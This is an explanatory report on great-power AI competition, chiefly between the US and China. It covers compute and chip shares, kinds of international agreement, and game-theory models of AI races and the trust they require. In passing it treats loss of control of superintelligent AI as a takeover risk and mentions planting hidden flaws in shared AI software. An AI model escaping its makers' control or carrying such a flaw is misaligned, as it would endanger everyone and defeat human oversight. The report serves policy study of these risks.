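# Great-power competition and the prospects for international agreements on AI

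## The powers, the technology and the kinds of agreement

Great-power competition over artificial intelligence (AI) is the rivalry among the strongest states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable AI systems and use them in their economies and armed forces. These states also share some dangers, since AI systems may act in ways their makers did not intend, and terrorists or criminals may use them to cause a catastrophe. International agreements on AI are attempts to contain such dangers while the rivalry continues. In this report, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run them.

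Scholars have no agreed test for a great power. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), ranked states on a combination of population, territory, resources, economic and military strength, and political competence. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), asked whether a state could put up a serious fight in a conventional war against the strongest state. The United States and China comfortably qualify by either standard. Russia's claim rests mostly on its nuclear arsenal and its veto in the UN Security Council. Britain and France also have vetoes, and their nuclear arsenals are smaller. India has nuclear weapons and the world's largest population but no permanent seat on the Council. The European Union makes trade and technology law for 27 states but is not itself a state. The ranking by AI capability is different, with a large gap between second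 place and third.

### Compute and chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in its running collection *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, put it at 78% for the first half of 2026.

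China's share depends on what one counts. By number of chips it is about 18%, as 何 reported, but many of those chips are weaker models. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip) through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all the compute in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their own data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because so little about those systems is public. A tenth is a reasonable central estimate of China's share, but the uncertainty is wide.

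No other power comes close. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, gave the EU less than 5% and every country outside the EU, the United States and China about 5% between them. That last group includes Britain, India and Russia. They look stronger in counts of data centres, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, warns that such counts ignore size. Britain has 523 data centres, more than China's 449, while Russia has 251, India 153 and the United States 5,427.

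American companies, led by Nvidia, design most AI chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading one. The fast memory these chips need comes from two South Korean firms and one American. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. US export controls, which limit sales of chips and chipmaking machines abroad, account for part of that gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

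The United States and China depend on each other, though unequally. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China has about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a semiconductor supply shock.

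A government does not necessarily control what its companies own or what is located on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records where the supplying firms have their headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but Switzerland hosts the work for only one of them. Vietnam hosts work on four elements and has a company supplying one. Firms from the United States and China appear in most or all of the chain's 14 layers, while most European countries hold several positions in fewer layers. Five American companies own an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, so a US president who promised to limit its use would have to bind those companies.

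### Models and military use

The strongest public models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind, though the size of the gap depends on the comparison. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead in November 2026 at six to nine months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a gap of six to twelve months for the most dangerous hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

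China has a seventh of the United States' compute but is less than a year behind in AI. That lag compares only the best model each side has published. Compute also limits how many people and companies a model can serve, and there the gap is wider. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies have competed for users with low prices and free downloads. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, judged in *Two Loops* (2026) that this approach was speeding the spread of Chinese AI worldwide and that the gap in capability had narrowed dramatically in 2025.

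Military use is much harder to compare because governments keep most of it secret. The US Defense Department began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that the country's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. Russia is well behind in frontier AI but has had years of practice in Ukraine, where both armies fly drones that can recognise a target after losing radio contact. A state that is weak in compute can therefore still matter to an agreement on military AI.

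The compute shares in the table below come from Epoch AI, except the EU's, which comes from MUFG and belongs to an earlier set of estimates. The model counts come from Stanford HAI and cover a hand-picked list of notable models, so they indicate little beyond scale.

| Power | Compute | Chip production | Notable models, 2025 | Military use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% of the world total since 2022 | Designs most AI chips; relies on Taiwan to make them | 50 | Project Maven since 2017 |
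| China | About 10% | Huawei, at under 4% of Nvidia's output | 30 | "Intelligent warfare" in its 2019 white paper |
| European Union | Under 5% | ASML, sole maker of the most advanced lithography machines | 1 | Member states run their own forces; the EU's AI Act exempts military systems |
| United Kingdom | No separate share; 523 data centres | Arm's processor designs | 1 | Defence AI strategy since 2022 |
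| India | No separate share; 153 data centres | Many chip designers, no leading AI chips | Not among the countries listed | Defence AI Council since 2019 |
| Russia | No separate share; 251 data centres | No leading AI chips | Not among the countries listed | Drones in Ukraine |

South Korea, which nobody calls a great power, produced five notable models in 2025, more than all of Europe.

### A ladder of agreements

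Great powers can make deals despite such rivalry. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear escalation and the spread of nuclear weapons (Werbach, 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists several motives for such cooperation. Some risks cross borders, so no state can manage them alone. Rivals may also want to make each other's behaviour more predictable, or to share a cost that neither could bear by itself, as with the International Space Station.

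"Agreement" covers very different things, and it helps to arrange them by how much they ask of the parties.

1. A dialogue commits governments only to talk. American and Chinese officials held one on AI in Geneva in May 2024.
2. An incident channel is a standing line for warnings and questions when something goes wrong. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.
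3. A political commitment is a public promise that is not legally binding. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
4. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or stockpile such weapons.
5. A verified limit is a restriction whose observance the parties can check. For AI it might be a ceiling on the compute that goes into training a single model. The nuclear counterpart is the 1987 treaty under which Washington and Moscow destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, while inspectors from each side watched the other.

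Writers often place a deal on the wrong rung. The 2024 nuclear statement was a sentence that the two governments published in their accounts of a meeting, with no treaty behind it, but Werbach calls it a signed agreement. The top two rungs also combine legal force with checks on compliance, and the two don't always go together. The Biological Weapons Convention is fully binding but has no inspectors. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 is roughly the reverse, since it let members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory but capped no weapons.

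### Reached, kept, useful

People often confuse three questions about any agreement: whether governments will reach it, whether they will keep it, and whether it will make anyone safer. A forecast of "yes" on one is weak evidence about the other two.

A country can join a treaty and still violate it. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and joined it, then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Members of the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, appear to have complied without trouble. But neither superpower much wanted nuclear weapons there, so it is hard to argue that the treaty removed a large danger.

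Risk can also fall without any agreement. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of a lock that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation, because putting such locks on Soviet weapons would make the United States safer too. Conversely, an agreement may do harm even if both sides keep it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint research on AI safety can make systems more capable as a side effect, expose secrets, or let one partner plant a hidden flaw in shared software. Whether a particular project is worth these risks depends on its technical content, which a count of signed agreements does not measure.

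### What three schools expect

Political scientists disagree about how much cooperation to expect between rivals. Realists such as Waltz and Mearsheimer start from the premise that no world government exists to protect a state from its neighbours. Each state must then worry about who gains more from a deal as well as whether it gains itself, so realists expect agreements between rivals to be few, undemanding and short-lived. Institutionalists accept most of this reasoning but are more hopeful about cooperation. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that selfish states still build institutions, because these supply information about who is complying and leave a state worse off if it cheats a partner it will deal with again. Constructivists doubt that interests are fixed. Alexander Wendt argued in the 1992 article *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* that states learn to be enemies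 or friends from how they treat each other, so contact, shared norms and hostile treatment can all change what governments want.

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons fits all three schools, so it is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. A realist can say that neither side gave up anything, since neither leader wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. An institutionalist can call the statement a first step that later talks might build on, and a constructivist can call it the beginning of a norm. An agreement that required one side to give up a real advantage would be a much better test.

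### Payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and analysts of the AI rivalry often use its terms. Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to race ahead with frontier AI or hold back. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one country, everything considered. The payoffs here are invented, and higher numbers are better.

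| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it serves A best whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so B races too, and each gets 2.

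That result is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Both would prefer the top-left box, where each gets 3, but it is not an equilibrium because either player could get 4 by racing instead. A promise alone to hold back does not change any of these numbers. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

If each country values mutual restraint at 5 instead of 3, perhaps because both have come to think that a race could end in disaster for everyone, neither has a dominant strategy any longer. A now prefers to hold back if B does, for 5 instead of 4, but still prefers to race if B races, for 2 instead of 1. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race. It is called a trust game because which equilibrium the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

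## Whether the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma

If the AI rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement will need penalties strong enough to change what cheating is worth, whereas in a trust game it mainly has to convince each government that the other will hold back. In the invented payoffs above, the two games differed only in whether mutual restraint was worth 3 or 5. Modellers have to derive such numbers from assumptions about what a winner gains, how likely a rushed system is to go wrong, and how bad that would be.

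Most of these models concern AI that doesn't exist yet. Some are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all of the mental work that people do. Others are about superintelligence, which would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every field. The models' conclusions may not apply to competition in chips, drones or chatbots.

### The first race model

The modelling begins with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly, and if the AI fails, there is a disaster.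 A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between them.

When two teams know nothing about anyone's capability and µ is 1, the risk depends on their enmity, e. If e is 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster and picks a safety level of 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. If e is 0.5, both teams choose full safety and the danger disappears. The risk is higher when each team can see how capable both are. The formulas then give a 67% chance of disaster when e is 1 and 42% when e is 0.5, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

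The model explains well why racers cut corners on safety, but it is a poor guide to treaties. It assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, which rules out a government that would rather lose to its enemy than risk extinction. The teams can slow down but cannot bargain. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust-building, joint projects and agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, but their model does not include these remedies.

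### RAND's two worlds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for RAND, an American research organisation, models a race between two countries rather than between teams. The countries simultaneously choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that diverts resources from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. That country gets A, and the other gets B, which covers whatever it gains from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of war, misuse or loss of control.

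The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is a country's expected gain from accelerating while its rival does not, which is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the gap between first and second prize. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. The gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and which game the countries are playing depends on whether c is larger or smaller than 1.6.

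| What the countries do | A country's payoff if c = 1 | A country's payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 3.4 | 1.4 |

When c is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. It yields 6.6 rather than 6 if the rival does not accelerate, and 5 rather than 3.4 if the rival does. When c is 3, accelerating is better only if the rival also accelerates, so the rivalry is a trust game.

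Despite its title, the RAND report doesn't establish that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues never estimate A, B, x or c. They do judge that incentives will favour acceleration until governments share an understanding of the dangers and have a way to coordinate.

This model depends heavily on the assumption that the whole cost c arrives as soon as one country accelerates and doesn't grow if the second joins in. A country whose rival is already racing therefore adds no danger by racing too, so it would never hold back alone, however large c is. Two rushed projects may well be more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation.

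They also let the game run over many rounds, with a probability p that any given round ends without AGI. Until AGI arrives, the countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they have. If each country fixes its pace in advance, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < R

where R is how much more a country earns per round when both are cautious than it would by accelerating alone. With c at 1, the bracket comes to 0.6. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, R has to exceed 0.6. If the chance is 10%, 0.07 is enough.

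A long wait for AGI makes restraint easier to sustain only if caution has the higher payoff in the meantime. It may not, since a company that releases a stronger model sooner tends to win customers. If accelerating alone earns 0.2 more per round, then by the same formula a long wait makes restraint harder to sustain. With c at 3, restraint is then an equilibrium if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, but not if the chance is 10%.

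Repetition also lets each country threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. If AGI is far off, this threat can sustain restraint as long as both countries do better under joint caution than under joint acceleration. But AGI arrives only once, so a country that cheats and gets there quickly never faces the punishment. The threat also depends on each country noticing when the other cheats.

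Repeated play makes the rivalry worse in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). In its basic game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first also worsen the rivalry. Conditions for cooperation can appear once Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment. Sabotage need not be destabilising, though. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of it to deter states from bidding for dominance. A model in which states can only race or pause leaves out sabotage, so it can't be used to determine which view is right.

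### How much trust a trust game needs

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence give stronger reasons not to race. Advocates of a US race generally assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. If so, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature. A state that cares above all about survival should therefore want nobody to build superintelligence.

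Katzke and Futerman assign payoffs of 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but their argument works only if the 2 goes to the country that races.) If the rival holds back with probability q, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, for racing. Holding back is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%, so they conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

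An example elsewhere in the same paper implies that a state would need much more confidence in its rival's restraint. The United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and gives itself a 90% chance of controlling it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it regards a Chinese victory as no better than extinction. It builds, because building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The example leaves out the risk of war, which would lower that threshold. Still, a treaty would be much harder to achieve if it had to make each side 90% confident rather than 11%, even though both figures come from situations in which everyone would be best off if nobody built superintelligence.

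A philosophy teacher's essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), gives a simple rule for telling the two games apart. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. Winning the race with a system that stays under control is worth W, losing to such a system costs W, and losing control costs everyone D. Let p be the probability that the builder loses control. Building alone is then worth (1 − p)W − pD. This is negative, and the game is a trust game, when

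p > W / (W + D)

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, p has to exceed 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The cost of losing to a rival doesn't affect this threshold, because the test for a prisoner's dilemma is whether a country would cheat on a rival that keeps its word, and such a rival can't win. But it strongly affects how much the country needs to trust its rival. If D is nine times W, p is 15%, and losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is at least 63% sure its rival will too. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the figure is 77%. And if p is 11%, barely past the threshold, a country needs 90% confidence even when losing is no worse than winning is good. A trust game can therefore be almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma. The essay calls an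 agreement feasible in any trust game, but this means only that mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and the essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

### Four outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one country be ahead of the other and let a catastrophe cost more than victory is worth. Two countries each choose to race or to pause. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

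- The capability gap, Δ, is 0 for equal rivals and grows with the leader's advantage.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much better off the first country to build superintelligence is than the second. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 coming second is just as good.
- The cost of lost control, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- The uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can outweigh a lead in capability.
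- The safety level, s, is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

A country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C in a catastrophe. The game has four possible outcomes. In *harmony*, both countries pause without needing assurance. *Trust* is an ordinary trust game. In *subversion*, the leader pauses while the country behind it races to overtake. In *preemption*, both race.

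Take equal rivals with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. Racing gives a country a boost of (1 − s)/σ = 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, which raises its chance against a pausing rival to 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%. Racing is therefore worth 0.8176 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two are equal when C is about 1.59. For equal rivals, the general formula for this conditional threshold, above which a country pauses if the other does, is

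C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^−1.5) × 0.5 − 1

With the numbers put in, that is 1/0.15 × 0.7769 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.59.

A rival that races is much harder to answer with a pause. The unconditional threshold, above which a country pauses whatever the other does, is

C = sW/(1 − s) × (e^1.5 − 1) × 0.5 − 1

which gives 0.85/0.15 × 3.4817 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.86. So both countries race if they think losing control would cost less than 1.59 times what a safe win is worth. Between 1.59 and 8.86 they are in a trust game, and above 8.86 both pause.

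If W falls to 0.7, the conditional threshold becomes 0.7/0.15 × 0.7769 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 0.81. Because this is below 1, the harm from a catastrophe no longer has to exceed the benefit of winning. The table applies the same formulas to other changes, one at a time.

| Change to the example | Pauses if the other does when C is above | Pauses regardless when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 8.86 |
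| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Racer's catastrophe risk of 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| Racer's catastrophe risk of 30% | 0.58 | 21.27 |

Subversion requires one country to be ahead of the other. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both moved at the same pace. The leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway and has the most to lose from a catastrophe. The other country races, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If the countries were equal, the same C would put them in a trust game.

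### Testing the assumptions

The 15% catastrophe risk is the least well supported of these inputs. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But those researchers estimated the total danger from advanced AI, and the model's input should be the extra danger from racing. In the model, a pause removes all risk, but if careful development is also dangerous, racing adds less than 15 percentage points.

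Raising the risk from 15% to 30% makes a mutual pause easier but more than doubles the unconditional threshold. The threshold rises because the model ties speed to danger. A country that takes twice the risk also gets twice the boost, so a rival that pauses alone falls further behind. In reality, some shortcuts might add a great deal of danger and very little speed.

"Pause" is also a misleading word, because when both countries pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. The model therefore describes careful development more than a moratorium. Suppose instead that a pause stopped all work, and that each country valued the status quo at 0.5, halfway between total victory and total defeat. A country that broke the pause would be certain to win the race. It would keep to the pause only if 0.85 − 0.15C were below 0.5, which requires C to be above about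 2.33. (The LessWrong essay's rule gives the same figure for a 15% risk.) A true moratorium is therefore somewhat harder to sustain than Roussel and colleagues' numbers imply.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each country chooses only once. Real governments can see each other building data centres and change course, but the RAND models differ on whether this helps. In Abraham and colleagues' model, it lets each side respond to restraint with restraint, while in Root's it intensifies the rivalry.

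Treating each state as a single actor is also a simplification. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and their payoffs differ from the country's. A company's owners would collect much of the gain from winning, while the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone. The companies could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma with one another even if Washington and Beijing were in a trust game. A government that wants to change its companies' payoffs can do so by law, which it can't do to a foreign rival. But Roussel and colleagues note that American parties also compete for the presidency every four years, which can make short-term gains more attractive than the country's long-term interest.

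Both countries in the model also agree about C. Suppose instead that two equal rivals disagree, with one putting C at 3 and the other at 1. The second races whatever its rival does. The first would pause if its rival did, but 3 is far below the 8.86 at which it would pause alone, so it races too. One government's low estimate of C is therefore enough to prevent a joint pause that would be possible if both put C at 3.

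Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising. Their evidence includes the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, Joe Biden's executive order on AI and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded. These show concern, but a poll can't establish whether a government's C is 0.5 or 5, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the paper's authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. The paper's algebra is still sound, but the evidence for its claim that a moratorium may be closer than people assume is much weaker.

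### The case for racing

Nothing so far refutes the argument for racing, because that argument doesn't need a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, argued in 2024 that any government alert enough to fear superintelligence would also see what it could gain from it. If a lead of a few months could become permanent dominance, a breakout, in which one party to an agreement secretly pulls ahead, would be very tempting. Even a government with no wish to cheat would have to worry that the other side was about to.

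The victim of a breakout also has no chance to respond. Hunter Ash, whom the same essay quotes, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without firing. A nuclear power can strike back if another attacks it, and this deters the attacker. A country that kept its promise not to build superintelligence would have nothing to strike back with, so it would have to be very sure its rival would comply before it agreed to stop. It is hard to see how it could be that sure without intrusive inspections.

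Holding back might not improve safety much either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing, but they reconstruct the case for this view in *Against racing to AGI*. On this argument, researchers can't easily learn how to control very capable systems by studying weaker ones, and may need capable AI to help them do the work at all. If so, a pause postpones the danger without reducing it much, and the additional risk from racing could be closer to 5% than to 15%. In Roussel and colleagues' example, that raises the conditional threshold from 1.59 to 2.93. Delay would also do harm if advanced AI would cure diseases. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps goes further and argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

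This argument is serious because a government could accept that the race is a trust game, prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and still conclude that it has to race. But such a government would gain from a reliable agreement, so the argument is only against holding back alone, not against negotiating. Racing may also persuade an undecided rival that it must race too, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. Aschenbrenner's prediction could therefore come true partly because governments act on it.

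### Whether winning is decisive

The case for racing depends heavily on how large the winner's advantage would be, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it is as large as racers suppose. They imagine AI progress as a long series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Military strength also depends on factories and large numbers of weapons, which better software can't supply quickly. And a country that is falling behind can steal the leader's models, train its own on their outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres.

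The obvious reply is that an intelligence explosion could give the winner a large advantage. If AI systems took over AI research and each generation quickly built a better one, a lead of months could widen into an enormous gap before the rival could steal or sabotage anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such speed would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. That is a good reason to fear the race, but it doesn't show that a country that kept control would gain only a small advantage. They concede that the question is open.

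They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. Because racing is dangerous, they cut the value of a mutual race to 1, which makes that outcome worse but leaves the dilemma in place. Because they doubt that racing would bring decisive victory, they then cut racing alone from 4 to 3, and write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This slightly overstates the change, because racing still never does worse than holding back. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The payoff for racing alone would have to fall below 3 before a country preferred restraint when its rival also held back. They look to deterrence and the added benefits of cooperation to create that preference.

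A country can also work to make its rival's victory less decisive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on withstanding and countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces instead of trying to win the race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this would lower W. With equal rivals and the other numbers unchanged, once W is below about 0.39, each country pauses if the other does, even if losing control is no worse than total defeat.

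Katzke and Futerman oppose racing because victory would be decisive, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose it partly because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Both can be right about the situations they describe, but many situations fall between them. A prisoner's dilemma fits best when an advantage would be well worth having but too gradual to threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent or provoke an attack, and the risk of losing control is small. Much of today's military and economic competition over AI resembles this case. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart, and they are optimistic only about a treaty confined to superintelligence.

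## What Washington and Beijing believe, and what changes their positions

In a trust game, a government holds back only if it thinks its rival will too. It has to judge this from speeches, budgets and behaviour, which usually fit more than one explanation.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis explained how two states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race. A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The second state arms in response, and the first takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

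Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether attack was easier than defence, and whether states could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. It is worst when attack is easier and the weapons look alike. If they look different, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive weapons, and it gets some warning when a neighbour buys offensive ones.

Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to separate, since a model that finds software flaws is equally useful for repairing and exploiting them. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews warnings that AI could help states find a rival's missile submarines or invent new biological weapons, but also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to protect nuclear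 deterrents. The paper adds that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may honestly disagree about who is ahead.

Jervis's earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), contrasted two models of a hostile relationship. In the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive and treats concessions as weakness, so firmness is the right policy. In the spiral model, the rival is frightened, and firmness frightens it more. Much of the American argument about China is about which model applies. Both models predict a large Chinese AI programme, so the existence of one doesn't settle the argument.

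### How a state earns trust

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Trustworthy and untrustworthy states would both promise to cooperate, so a promise doesn't show which kind a state is. A state can show that it is trustworthy by making a sacrifice that an untrustworthy state would refuse to make.

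The invented payoffs used earlier show how large a sacrifice the act has to be. Suppose country B values mutual restraint at 5 if B is trustworthy and at 3 if it isn't. Either way, B gets 4 from racing alone, 2 if both countries race and 1 from holding back alone. Country A is trustworthy, and B knows this, but A is only 40% sure that B is. A needs to be more than 50% sure to hold back, so both race and each gets 2.

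Now suppose B could persuade A to hold back by making some gesture. If A held back, a trustworthy B would gain 3, as its payoff would rise from 2 to 5. An untrustworthy B would race and gain only 2, as its payoff would rise from 2 to 4. A gesture that lowers B's payoff by between 2 and 3 is therefore convincing, because only a trustworthy B would make it. If the gesture lowered B's payoff by less than 2, an untrustworthy B would make it too, and if it lowered it by more than 3, neither would.

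This range narrows when a state fears that the other won't respond. If B thinks there is only a 50% chance that A will respond, and can wait to see whether it does, the gesture has to involve a loss of between 1 and 1.5. Two trustworthy states that doubt each other may therefore never make a gesture large enough to matter.

Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A state planning to invade Western Europe would hardly have done this.

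An equivalent for AI is hard to find, because a government can't show its rival a model it decided not to train. An act is also uninformative if it has another obvious motive. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing, but Beijing has little reason to find the sales reassuring, because Nvidia wanted the revenue.

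### When it helps to know more

Rivals can be less safe when they know more about each other's capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, disclosure raises the average risk of disaster between bitter enemies from 50% to 67%. The effect in any one race depends on the gap between the rivals, because the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead and still win. On a scale from 0 to 1, a lead of 0.8 cuts the risk to 20%, but a lead of 0.1 raises it to 90%. Disclosure reduces the risk only if the lead is above 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

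Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager study this trade-off in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, a more capable racer is more likely to win but isn't certain to. They compare races in which racers know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead nearly guarantees a win. Information can make a race safer or more dangerous, because a racer that learns it is far ahead can be more careful, but racers that learn they are level take more risks.

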